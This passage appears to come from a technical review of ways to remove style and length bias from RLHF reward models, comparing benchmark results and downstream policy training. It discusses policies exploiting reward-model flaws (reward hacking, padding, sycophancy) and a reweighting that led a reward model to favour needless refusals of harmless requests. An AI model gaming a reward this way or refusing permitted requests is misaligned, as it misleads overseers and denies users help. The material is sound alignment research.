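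CIRM can be roughly compared with the length penalty by scaling the penalty down to the same gain on Hard. The full penalty raised GRM's accuracy by 5.6 points on Hard and lowered it by 2.7 on Easy. If both effects shrink in proportion, about a third of the penalty would match CIRM's gain on Hard and lower Easy accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 for CIRM. This 0.4-point difference is too small to show that editing neurons avoids the trade-off. A proper test would increase the number of edited neurons until Hard accuracy rose by five or ten points. Policies trained on CIRM's labels did improve on several chat measures, but that doesn't show that the reward models had lost their bias towards style.

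### SteerRM: removing features for Markdown

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, as *BiasReducer* does, but it takes existing ones trained on the Llama 3.1 language model and searches their features for signs of Markdown.

For SteerRM, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of answers, each pair with the same words, once with Markdown and once without. SteerRM ranked the reward model's features by how much, and how consistently, their activity increased when Markdown was present, and kept the top ten from the first ten layers. Some of these responded to bold markers or headings. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets the ten features to zero, rebuilds the hidden state from the remaining features and passes it to the next layer. This adds about 10 to 15 per cent to the computation.

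The team applied the method to six reward models based on Llama 3.1 and one based on Gemma 2. These are the changes in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | −6.7 | −2.2 | +7.4 | −0.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −5.6 | −0.7 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | −4.2 | −1.5 | +3.4 | −0.7 |
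| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −3.6 | −0.7 | +6.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| Average of the six | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.5 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B-sftreg | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 |

Unlike CIRM, SteerRM clearly reduces the preference for style. The losses on Easy are expected, since SteerRM takes away a shortcut. The small drop on Normal, which occurred in all seven models, is harder to explain that way because both answers there have the same style. It may come from removing features that also carry information about content, such as one the team identified that responds to headings and code blocks in software documentation. Rebuilding the hidden state also introduces small errors, which could contribute to the drop. Scoring answers with the rebuilt state but no features removed would help separate the two causes.

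The gain on Hard depends heavily on which features are removed. When Sun and colleagues chose features for the Skywork model using 500 pairs of answers from RM-Bench, the Hard gain rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points. The loss on Easy grew from 5.0 to 6.9 points, and the loss on Normal shrank slightly. Wang and colleagues cite the higher Hard gain as SteerRM's strongest result, but it isn't a held-out result, because the features were chosen using answers from the same benchmark.

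Overfitting may not account for the whole four-point difference, though. Seven of the ten features were the same in both versions, and small changes to the list can have large effects. With 1,000 synthetic pairs instead of 500, nine of the ten features stayed the same, yet the Hard gain fell to 6.8 points. With 50 pairs, the method lost 8.1 points on Easy and 4.6 on Normal, and gained 0.8 on Hard.

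Reusing one model's features on another is riskier still. Sun and colleagues applied the features chosen for Skywork to the other five Llama models. The Tulu model gained 28.4 points on Hard but lost 37.7 on Easy and 10.4 on Normal, and its overall score fell from 66.5 to 60.0. The base model from the RewardBench 2 project gained 1.3 points on Hard but lost 13.1 on Easy.

HARVE and the probes improved targeted accuracy without a sparse autoencoder by removing only each answer's own component along the bias direction. Sun and colleagues, however, argue that effective debiasing requires sparse features. They base this on a baseline that subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain answers from the hidden states, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48 and 60 per cent. That baseline subtracts the same vector from every answer, whether or not it contains Markdown, so its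 failure is a reason to avoid that particular subtraction but only weak evidence against direction edits in general.

### Hard points gained for each Easy point lost

Dividing the gain on Hard by the loss on Easy gives a rough exchange rate for each correction.

| Correction | Reward model | Hard gained | Easy lost | Hard gained per Easy point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | GRM | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
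| | FsfairX | 9.7 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Regression | GRM | 21.3 | 17.2 | 1.2 |
| | FsfairX | 30.3 | 28.8 | 1.1 |
| CIRM | GRM | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| | FsfairX | −0.8 | −0.5 | No gain on Hard |
| SteerRM | Average of six | 7.3 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| SteerRM, features from RM-Bench | Skywork | 13.2 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

Even a perfect correction would lower the Easy score. If a fix removed FsfairX's preference for style and changed nothing else, both Easy and Hard should end up near the Normal score of 75.7. Easy would fall by 12.7 points and Hard would rise by 25.9, a gain of about 2 points on Hard for each point lost on Easy. The length penalty came fairly close to that rate on both models, and the regression fell well short of it.

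The rate tends to look better for weak corrections. A biased model gets many Hard pairs wrong by only a narrow margin, so a weak correction fixes many of them, while it gets most Easy pairs right by a wide margin. As the correction gets stronger, each further point gained on Hard means a larger loss on Easy. CIRM's rate of 3.8 for GRM is also based on a loss of only half a point, and would halve if the loss were a full point.

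The rate also doesn't distinguish between removing a bias and reversing it. Some of FsfairX's 30-point gain under the regression comes from its new preference for plain answers, but the calculation counts every point as an improvement. It also leaves out the Normal split, where the penalty caused no loss and SteerRM caused an average loss of one point. Only the penalty, the regression and CIRM were tested on the same two reward models, so it is uncertain how SteerRM compares with them.

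## How do gains and losses differ across chat, code, maths and safety?

Edits to the reward head raise accuracy most in chat and much less in maths and safety, at least on RM-Bench's Hard split, where the better answer has the plainer style. Some reward models get worse in one domain even though their average accuracy rises. The table shows the change in Hard accuracy, in percentage points, for models that Liu and colleagues edited with HARVE and models that Liu and colleagues edited with BiasReducer-M, which combines up to four edits. The safety column combines prompts the chatbot should refuse with prompts it should answer.

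| Edit | Reward model | Chat | Code | Maths | Safety | Average by prompt | Average by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARVE | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | +23.5 | −7.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +5.1 | +7.0 |
| | InternLM2-1.8B | −4.4 | +12.3 | −1.5 | −3.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| | GRM-3B | +32.6 | +20.9 | −7.4 | −0.8 | +3.6 | +11.3 |
| | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | +9.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
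| | RM-Mistral-7B | +37.2 | +24.0 | +22.1 | +12.4 | +20.7 | +23.9 |
| | FsfairX-8B | +10.6 | +6.7 | +1.4 | +3.6 | +3.9 | +5.6 |
| | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | +18.3 | +12.4 | +6.2 | +0.4 | +6.5 | +9.3 |
| | InternLM2-20B | +6.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | +2.8 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| | Mean of eight | +16.7 | +8.5 | +2.9 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +7.8 |
| BiasReducer-M | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | +12.9 | +7.0 | +7.3 | +4.8 | +7.0 | +8.0 |
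| | GRM-3B | +23.4 | +10.5 | +2.9 | −0.3 | +5.2 | +9.1 |
| | RM-Mistral-7B | +17.4 | +4.3 | +10.9 | +11.9 | +10.7 | +11.1 |
| | InternLM2-7B | +20.8 | +13.2 | −0.9 | +5.2 | +5.7 | +9.6 |
| | GRM-8B | +19.0 | +21.5 | +15.4 | +4.0 | +13.0 | +15.0 |
| | Mean of five | +18.7 | +11.3 | +7.1 | +5.1 | +8.3 | +10.6 |

### Losses that the average hides

Under HARVE, the smaller InternLM2 model gained 12.3 points in code but got worse at chat, maths and both kinds of safety prompt, so its average barely changed. On safety prompts that should be answered, it lost 5.5 points, or about 26 of 471 comparisons.

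HARVE targeted the same four legal flaws in GRM-3B and Skywork's smallest model, at the same edit strength of 1.25, but the two models got worse in different domains. GRM-3B lost 7.4 points in maths, about 117 of 1,587 comparisons, while gaining 32.6 in chat and improving at code. Skywork's smallest model lost 7.0 points in code but improved at maths, and its average rose by 5.1. A developer therefore can't tell from the choice of flaws which domain will get worse.

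The maths loss that HARVE reports for GRM-3B may not be real. HARVE and BiasReducer tested the same released model, and their scores for the unedited version agree to within a point in chat, code and safety. In maths, however, the unedited model scored 36.2 in HARVE and 25.7 in BiasReducer. The edited versions scored 28.9 and 28.6, so HARVE reports a loss and BiasReducer a gain. Neither paper explains why the starting scores differ. If 25.7 is also the right starting score for HARVE's test, HARVE raised the model's maths accuracy by about three points.

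Scores fall less often under BiasReducer-M (two of 20 domain results) than under HARVE (nine of 32). BiasReducer limits how much accuracy can be lost and chooses its edits to suit RM-Bench's own answers, and either could explain part of the difference.

### Averaging by prompt or by domain

The last two columns of the table can differ by a factor of three because RM-Bench has four times as many maths prompts as chat prompts. (Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also give a figure of 183 chat prompts, but only 129 reproduces HARVE's published averages.) To count every prompt equally, multiply the changes in chat, code, maths, harmful requests and harmless requests by their numbers of prompts. GRM-3B's gain under HARVE is then

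(129 × 32.6 + 228 × 20.9 − 529 × 7.4 + 284 × 0.6 − 157 × 3.2) / 1,327 ≈ 3.6

If the four domains count equally, it is

(32.6 + 20.9 − 7.4 − 0.8) / 4 ≈ 11.3

Maths makes up 40 per cent of the first average and 25 per cent of the second, while chat's share rises from 10 to 25 per cent. HARVE's table describes its average as covering five categories, with safety split in two. A plain mean of those five would give a third figure, 8.7, but the published numbers match only the average by prompt.

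BiasReducer's averages also count every prompt equally, whereas the benchmark's official scoring counts the four domains equally. Wang and colleagues use equal domain weights too in their work on patterning, which reweights the training pairs. Comparing BiasReducer-M's mean gain of 8.3 points with patterning's 14.2 therefore exaggerates the difference, because BiasReducer-M's gain is 10.6 when the domains count equally. Even the adjusted figures are not directly comparable, because the two methods were tested on different reward models.

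The choice of average also helps to explain why the total that Li and colleagues published for DIR's milder penalty doesn't match the mean of the Easy, Normal and Hard scores. It exactly matches the mean of the four domain scores. One of these three difficulty scores is probably wrong, most likely Hard, because its printed value of 47.88 is identical to another method's score in the same table.

Neither average reflects how people use chatbots, since the size of each domain depends on how many prompts passed the benchmark's checks. Counting domains equally gives each chat comparison about four times the influence of a maths comparison, which makes the result noisier. The domain scores are more useful to a developer than either average.

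### Why chat gains more than code or maths

In RM-Bench, correct chat answers in the most elaborate style are about ten times as long as the concise versions, while maths answers are about twice as long and code answers only a third longer. An edit along a length-related direction should therefore affect chat most.

Extra length is also more often padding in chat, where the prompts ask for facts and a couple of sentences can contain the fact that decides which response is better. In maths, the concise version summarises a longer solution and may leave out steps that show why the answer is right. A careful judge could reasonably find a short correct proof less convincing than its full version. Code has a similar problem when a summary drops an explanation of how the program handles an unusual input.

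The starting scores help explain why code gained more than maths. Before HARVE, the eight models averaged 30 per cent on Hard in chat, 35 in code and 50 in maths. Guessing would score 50, so removing a preference for style can raise a score of 35 considerably without making the model any better at judging code. Length can't explain the difference, because code answers vary least in length.

HARVE's results look similar. After the edit, the models averaged 46 per cent in chat, 43 in code and 53 in maths, and only one of the eight exceeded 50 per cent in code, by less than a point. RM-Mistral accounts for nearly all of the average gain in maths. The other seven models gained, on average, 13.7 points in chat, 6.2 in code and 0.2 in maths.

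The three InternLM2 models in the table had less to gain in maths, where they started between 67 and 70 per cent on Hard and each lost 0.9 to 1.5 points. Their chat scores started between 19 and 29 per cent, so a reward model can show a severe style bias in one domain and little in another, even though it scores both with the same head.

Fine-tuning spread its gains more evenly across domains than a single head edit did. In the tests of *BiasReducer*, RRM-style fine-tuning, which adds answers from other prompts to the training data, raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points in chat, 3.3 in code, 5.2 in maths and 2.6 in safety. The single head edit (BiasReducer-S) raised it by 13.9 points in chat, 8.7 in code and 5.1 in maths. The edit's advantage therefore came mainly from the domains where the models had started furthest below chance.

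### What happens on the Easy and Normal splits

HARVE and BiasReducer report domain scores only for Hard, so a gain there could come with an equal loss on Easy. Patterning reports them for all three splits. The table below shows the changes for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model under the three-loss target and the fifteen-loss target, which set separate goals for each category.

| Category | Three losses: Easy | Normal | Hard | Fifteen losses: Easy | Normal | Hard |
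|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +1.1 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +4.5 | +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Maths | −11.4 | −2.2 | +13.7 | −17.2 | −1.8 | +22.7 |
| Safety, should refuse | −6.3 | +0.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Safety, should answer | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +1.0 | +9.8 |

In chat, the three-loss target did almost exactly what a style correction should do. Easy accuracy fell from 90.5 to 65.5 per cent, while Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent. Normal accuracy rose by 1.1 points, so the model still judged content as well as before. The 36-point gain on Hard is evidence of a smaller style bias, but only the gain on Normal bears on whether the model's judgement improved.

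Code scores hardly changed, even though the original model scored 73.0 per cent on Easy and only 29.1 on Hard. Its Normal score was 52.2, close to guessing, so a slight preference for the richer style could decide many pairs. The fifteen-loss target pushed harder on code than on any other category but gained only 2.1 points on Hard. Reweighting these training pairs apparently does little to change how the model scores code, whereas HARVE and BiasReducer could do so by editing the head directly.

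Domain scores that combine all three splits can hide large, opposing changes in the individual splits. In DIR, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 changed chat by +2.3 points, code by +1.2, and maths and safety by −0.2 each, while the Easy score fell by 14 points and the Hard score rose by about 16.

### Safety is two opposed tests

A reward model that scores every refusal higher will do better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones that sound alarming. This trade-off is usually bad, because most reward models already handle harmful requests well. In HARVE's tests, the eight models initially scored between 89 and 98 per cent on the Hard comparisons for harmful requests, but between 45 and 86 per cent on the Hard comparisons for harmless requests.

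Under HARVE, GRM-3B was the only one of the eight models to improve on harmful requests (by 0.6 points) while getting worse on harmless ones (by 3.2). The edit may have made it favour cautious answers, because one of the targeted flaws was the removal of proper caveats from legal answers, and GRM-3B had ranked all 20 training pairs for that flaw wrongly. But HARVE corrected the same flaw in the other seven models, and six of them improved on both kinds of request, with RM-Mistral gaining 24.6 points on harmless ones. The smaller InternLM2 model got worse on both kinds, so a new preference for refusals can't explain its losses.

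BiasReducer's safety scores combine harmful and harmless requests, so they don't show such trade-offs. For example, BiasReducer-S lowered GRM-3B's combined score by 1.3 points. If accuracy on harmful requests stayed the same, accuracy on harmless ones must have fallen by 3.7 points.

### How patterning made a reward model favour refusals

The worst loss in any domain came from patterning's three-loss target. On harmless requests in the Easy split, the repaired model's accuracy in preferring a full, helpful answer to a plainer refusal fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent, little better than chance.

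Much of this came from a new bias against length. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, where the helpful answer is the plainer one, whereas a bias towards refusals alone would have lowered it. But accuracy fell by 16.8 points on Normal, where the styles match, so the model had also begun to favour refusals. That fall accounts for nearly all of the 1.5-point drop in the overall Normal score, which would otherwise suggest a slight general loss of judgement.

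Patterning gives every training pair its own weight, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They suspected pairs that resembled the failing test, with a long, helpful answer marked as better than a short refusal. To find them, they searched the responses for phrases such as "I must decline" and compared the average weights of groups of pairs. A weight of 1 leaves a pair unchanged, and the average over all 74,508 pairs was 0.97.

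| Training pairs | Number | Average weight | Share with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen answer is a refusal | 2,384 | 0.96 | Not given |
| Only the rejected answer is a refusal | 3,466 | 0.51 | Not given |
| … and the chosen answer is more than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 | 27.3% |
| … and the chosen answer is up to twice as long | 587 | 0.67 | 19.8% |
| … and the chosen answer is no longer | 767 | 1.07 | 2.6% |

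Patterning sharply reduced the weight of the 2,112 pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, and it reversed the labels of about 580 of them. In one of the 2,112 pairs, the user asks for a scene in which two characters put out a campfire. The chosen answer describes the scene, and the rejected one is a refusal to explain how to smother a campfire. Reversing the labels of a pair like this trains the model to score the needless refusal higher.

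Length accounts for about 60 per cent of this reduction, and the rest seems specific to refusals. The estimate comes from pairs in which the rejected answer was not a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long as the rejected one. Those pairs had an average weight of 0.56. Of the 2,112 pairs, 1,956 came from WildGuard, and all but one of those had harmless prompts.

To test the explanation, the team set the weights of these pairs back to 1, left the other weights unchanged and retrained the model five times.

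| Change from the original model (points) | Patterning | Patterning with the 2,112 weights restored |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests, Easy | −44.1 | −13.3 |
| Harmless requests, Normal | −16.8 | −4.5 |
| Harmless requests, Hard | +14.2 | +17.9 |
| All domains, Easy | −14.0 | −10.9 |
| All domains, Normal | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| All domains, Hard | +14.2 | +14.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Restoring less than 3 per cent of the weights removed about 70 per cent of the loss on Easy and kept the whole gain on Hard. This is much stronger evidence than the low weights alone, because nothing else about the training data changed. The remaining 13-point loss must have other causes, and a likely one is the many other pairs whose weights fell because the chosen answer was longer.

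The fifteen-loss target avoided the collapse without this correction, but it lost more on Easy maths pairs and on RewardBench 2. With the 2,112 weights restored, the three-loss target improved the overall RM-Bench score by about 1.3 points, close to the fifteen-loss target's 1.7. It also gained more on Hard and dropped less on RewardBench 2 than the fifteen-loss target did. The team found the faulty weights by studying failures on RM-Bench, so part of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark's prompts. The RewardBench 2 results are only averages, so they don't show whether the correction also reduced needless refusals there.

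## Do benchmark gains carry over to the models trained on the reward?

Benchmark gains carry over only in part. In the few tests so far, repaired reward models have led to shorter and less flattering answers, while quality rose slightly or stayed the same. Some large benchmark gains made no difference to which answers a reward model selected. An edit that looks good early in training can look bad later, and a policy that no longer gains reward from one flaw may start exploiting another.

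### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

A reward model's accuracy gives some indication of how training will go. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding of *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that accuracy on human preferences is the best predictor of training results. As noted earlier, though, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results among the best models.

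Shinoda and colleagues found little or no correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the performance of policies trained on its labels. They labelled data for DPO with nine reward models: GRM, FsfairX, three corrected versions of each, and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. The rank correlations between the models' overall RM-Bench scores and the win rates of the resulting policies were between −0.07 and 0.27. INF-ORM was the most accurate of the nine, but the Llama policy trained on its labels had a length-controlled win rate of 40.6 per cent, against 44.5 per cent for one trained on labels from the 2-billion-parameter GRM with a simple length penalty.

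One reason is that some ranking errors matter more in training than others. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In this invented example, two reward models score the same four answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| First reward model | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
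| Second reward model | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Each reward model gets one of the six pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 83 per cent. The average score is 2.5 in every row. The first model still scores A and B above the average, so training on it reinforces the two good answers. Training on the second reinforces C, a poor answer, and makes B less likely.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that what matters is whether the reward model puts each answer on the correct side of the average. They calculate how far the reward head would have to move before an answer changed sides:

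distance = |score − average score| / ‖h − average h‖

Their training method gives less weight to answers when this distance is small. The formula also applies to repairs. Removing a bias direction moves the head by α|w·v|, so only answers whose distance is no greater than that can change sides. Before training, a developer could count those answers in a sample from the policy.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the updates ten times as large in RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others for the same prompt. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels the effect. RLHF may also work better when the reward model and policy come from the same base model. Fein and colleagues cite this observation from Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench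 2.

### Length corrections and CIRM in DPO

Shinoda and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of corrected reward models used in training. For each of 60,000 prompts, they used a reward model to score five answers written by the policy, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on these preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policies' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2. The raw win rate uses its judgements without adjustment, while the length-controlled rate adjusts statistically for differences in answer length.

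The table shows the average change relative to using the uncorrected reward model, across two reward models and two policies. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Correction | Length-controlled win rate (points) | Raw win rate (points) | MT-Bench | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | +5.4 | −5.3 | −0.07 | −452 |
| Regression on length | +3.5 | −2.9 | −0.08 | −261 |
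| CIRM | +2.2 | +1.4 | 0.00 | −16 |

The length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate and lowered the raw win rate for all four combinations. Part of the drop in the raw rate may come from the judge's bias towards long answers, but the penalty also overcorrected. With GRM, the share of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen fell from 55 to 26 per cent, so DPO trained the policy to write shorter answers. The Llama policy's answers averaged 1,571 characters after DPO, down from 1,968 before.

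RM-Bench would not have predicted this, because the regression changed GRM far more than the penalty did on that benchmark. In the DPO data, the regression barely changed GRM's choices, and the longer answer still won 53 per cent of the time. The Llama policy's answers became 74 characters shorter with the regression and 622 shorter with the penalty. The strength of both corrections depends on the answers being scored, so a benchmark can't measure it for all data.

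CIRM, which holds selected neurons at their median activity, had the best average results on the raw win rate. Shinoda and colleagues describe its improvements as consistent, although three of the twelve results fell slightly. With FsfairX, win rates rose by 1.5 to 2.4 points. A weaker preference for length can't be the cause, because the longer answer won 63 per cent of the pairs both before and after the correction. Chance could explain gains of this size, because the standard error of a win rate over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can be as high as 1.8 points and each result appears to come from one training run. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of the four cases and fell by 0.3 in the other.

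### Best-of-64: a flaw the answers didn't exercise

Fein and colleagues tested their length edit by using reward models to choose among 64 answers to each of 807 school mathematics questions. The small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote the answers. They built the length directions from 512 other questions. The first column of results shows the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question.

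| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy of chosen answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3 → 68.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8 → 65.7 |

Average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, the oldest model, which chose a correct answer to about 29 more questions. No other model's result changed by more than two questions.

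The earlier tests of the length edit had given the opposite result, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 gaining the most on padded answers and DeBERTa getting much worse. But the padded answers in those tests were rewrites. Among the answers the small policy wrote itself, the newer models' scores hardly varied with length, so there was little bias to remove. DeBERTa's scores did vary with length, and removing that variation helped even though the model remained a poor judge of mathematics. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could still drift towards answers that expose the newer models' length bias, but selecting from a fixed set of answers can't show whether it would.

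The team also tested the edit on 512 AlpacaEval prompts. For four reward models, the answers chosen after the edit beat those chosen before it in 51.5 to 54.4 per cent of comparisons, after adjustment for length. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 the figure was 46.2 per cent, a statistically significant loss. For this test, the researchers built each direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to a prompt, without matching them for quality. The direction may have reflected quality as well as length, which could explain the loss.

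The regression did worse than the edit in both settings. It lowered average accuracy on the mathematics questions to 61.2 per cent, mostly because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 lost 3.6 points.

### Policies trained on BiasReducer's reward

Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, one using the original RM-Mistral reward model and the other using a version edited by BiasReducer-M, and kept everything else the same. After 80 rounds of training, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each policy's answers to 100 held-out prompts from 1 to 10, under instructions not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone. It separately marked answers that were needlessly long or sycophantic.

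| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Needlessly long (%) | Sycophantic (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53 | 6 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 8 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 4 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66 | 6 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 3 | 291 |

The edit prevented most of the padding that training on the original reward model had caused in Qwen. It also made Llama's answers shorter than they had been before training. Quality was 0.24 points higher for Qwen and practically the same for Llama.

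With 100 answers per policy, the drops in needless length are larger than chance would usually produce. The sycophancy results are less certain, since Qwen's fall from 8 to 4 per cent is a difference of four answers. RM-Mistral was also a favourable case, because it gained the most on Arena-StyleConflict (35.8 points) of the five reward models Liu and colleagues edited, and the training prompts came from the same chatbot arena as that test. Policies trained on a reward model that gained less might have improved less.

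The researchers also used the two versions of RM-Mistral to choose among 16, 64 or 256 answers, which shows the effect of stronger selection.

| Policy | Answers to choose from | Quality | Needlessly long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65 → 55 |
| | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64 → 55 |
| | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65 → 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70 → 57 |
| | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72 → 57 |
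| | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74 → 62 |

As the number of answers grew, the edited model's advantage in quality nearly vanished for Qwen and shrank for Llama, and its choices became somewhat wordier. A remaining length bias would have this effect under heavier selection. The trend is uncertain, though, because BiasReducer-S, which makes a single edit, kept an advantage of 0.13 to 0.14 points with 256 answers. None of these tests optimised hard enough to trace the over-optimisation curve, so they can't show whether the edit delays the point at which quality starts to fall. The tests of policies trained with REFORM were also too mild to show whether it delays that point.

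### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Training a policy is expensive, so developers would like to know beforehand how an edit to the reward model will affect it. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) propose a forecast that needs only answers from the current policy and their scores under the old and new reward models.

The idea comes from a simple model of training. Suppose a step multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For a small η, the average amount of any feature f changes by about η × Cov(f, r), where the covariance compares answers to the same prompt. If an edit changes each answer's reward by Δr, the policy should therefore move, relative to one that keeps the old reward, by

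change in f ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr)

where κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Wang and colleagues call this the *covariance predictor*. It can forecast changes in features that the edit was never meant to touch. In this invented example, an edit takes one point off every answer with headers:

| Answer | Headers | Words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 400 | −1 |
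| 2 | Yes | 400 | −1 |
| 3 | No | 600 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 600 | 0 |

The covariance of the score change with headers is −0.25, so headers should become rarer. Its covariance with word count is +50, so answers should also get longer. This is because the policy's longer answers happen to be the ones without headers, which now score higher relative to those with headers.

The researchers compared this with a more obvious method, the *price predictor*, which measures how much the score drops when they delete a feature and forecasts from the change in that drop. They can't measure the drop for length, because nobody can delete length without changing the rest of an answer. The drops for separate features also don't add up to the drop from deleting them together. Deleting headers and bold text from the policies' answers lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting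 list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

### Edits of known size

To test the forecasts, Wang and colleagues needed reward models that differed in known ways. They chose four features: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of outside resources. They paired each answer with a copy that lacked one of these features, then trained the reward models on the same 5,997 pairs, varying only the labels.

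The training labels were probabilities. If the original reward model scored an answer one point above its copy without headers, a *placebo* reward model learned to prefer the answer with probability σ(1), or 0.73, so it was retrained in the same way but kept the old preferences. A treated model might instead learn σ(1 + 4), or 0.99, to raise the value it places on headers, or σ(1 − 4), or 0.05, to lower it. Comparing each treated model with the placebo separates the effect of the edit from the effect of retraining.

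Testing every combination of a higher and a lower value for four features would take 16 reward models. The team used eight, chosen so that for any two features, each combination of values appeared equally often. This *fractional factorial design* halves the number of reward models but makes some interactions between features impossible to tell apart.

The team started with six policies, all versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already trained for 600 steps on the original reward. They trained each policy for 200 more steps with the placebo and, separately, with each of the eight treated reward models, making 54 runs. They fixed all the forecasts before the runs began. They used a gold reward from two Skywork-Reward-V2 models as a stand-in for true quality.

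A rule set in advance excluded two of the eight treated models from the main analysis because their answers grew too long. For the other six, the covariance predictor forecast the same direction of change from all six starting points for 20 of 24 changes, and all 20 forecasts were correct at the end of training. It explained 82 per cent of the standardised change in headers, list markers and length, on a scale where forecasting no change scores zero. The price predictor explained 50 per cent. The difference came almost entirely from length, where the covariance predictor explained 84 per cent and the price predictor 7 per cent.

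The researchers fitted the size of κ for each feature to these same runs, so the 82 per cent isn't a pure prediction. In a stricter test, they kept those values fixed and replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 pairs, with one of three better models trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. The covariance predictor correctly predicted all seven consistent directions and explained 66 per cent of the change. When they repeated the factorial experiment with GRPO, it correctly predicted all 22 consistent directions and explained 75 per cent of the change.

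### The best edit at step 30 was the worst at step 200

The same formula can forecast quality if the gold reward replaces f. It can also forecast the gap between the original reward and the gold reward, which measures how much the policy exploits the original reward model's errors. Over steps 20 to 30, the rank correlation between the forecast and actual effects of the six edits was 0.94 for the gap and 0.89 for the gold reward. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap was −0.77.

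The table ranks the six edits by early gold reward, expressed as the difference from the placebo in standard deviations. It leaves out resource lists, which were rare.

| Value of headers and bold | Value of lists | Value of summaries | Late change in length | Gold reward, steps 20–30 | Gold reward, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Lower | +1.54 | +0.010 | −0.220 |
| Lower | Lower | Lower | +1.28 | +0.006 | −0.118 |
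| Higher | Higher | Higher | +0.81 | 0.000 | −0.024 |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | +2.01 | −0.003 | −0.184 |
| Higher | Lower | Higher | +0.54 | −0.015 | −0.064 |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | +1.18 | −0.029 | −0.104 |

All six policies ended with longer answers and lower gold reward than the placebo policy. The edit that looked best after 30 steps did the most damage after 200, so a developer who tested these edits with short runs would have picked the wrong one.

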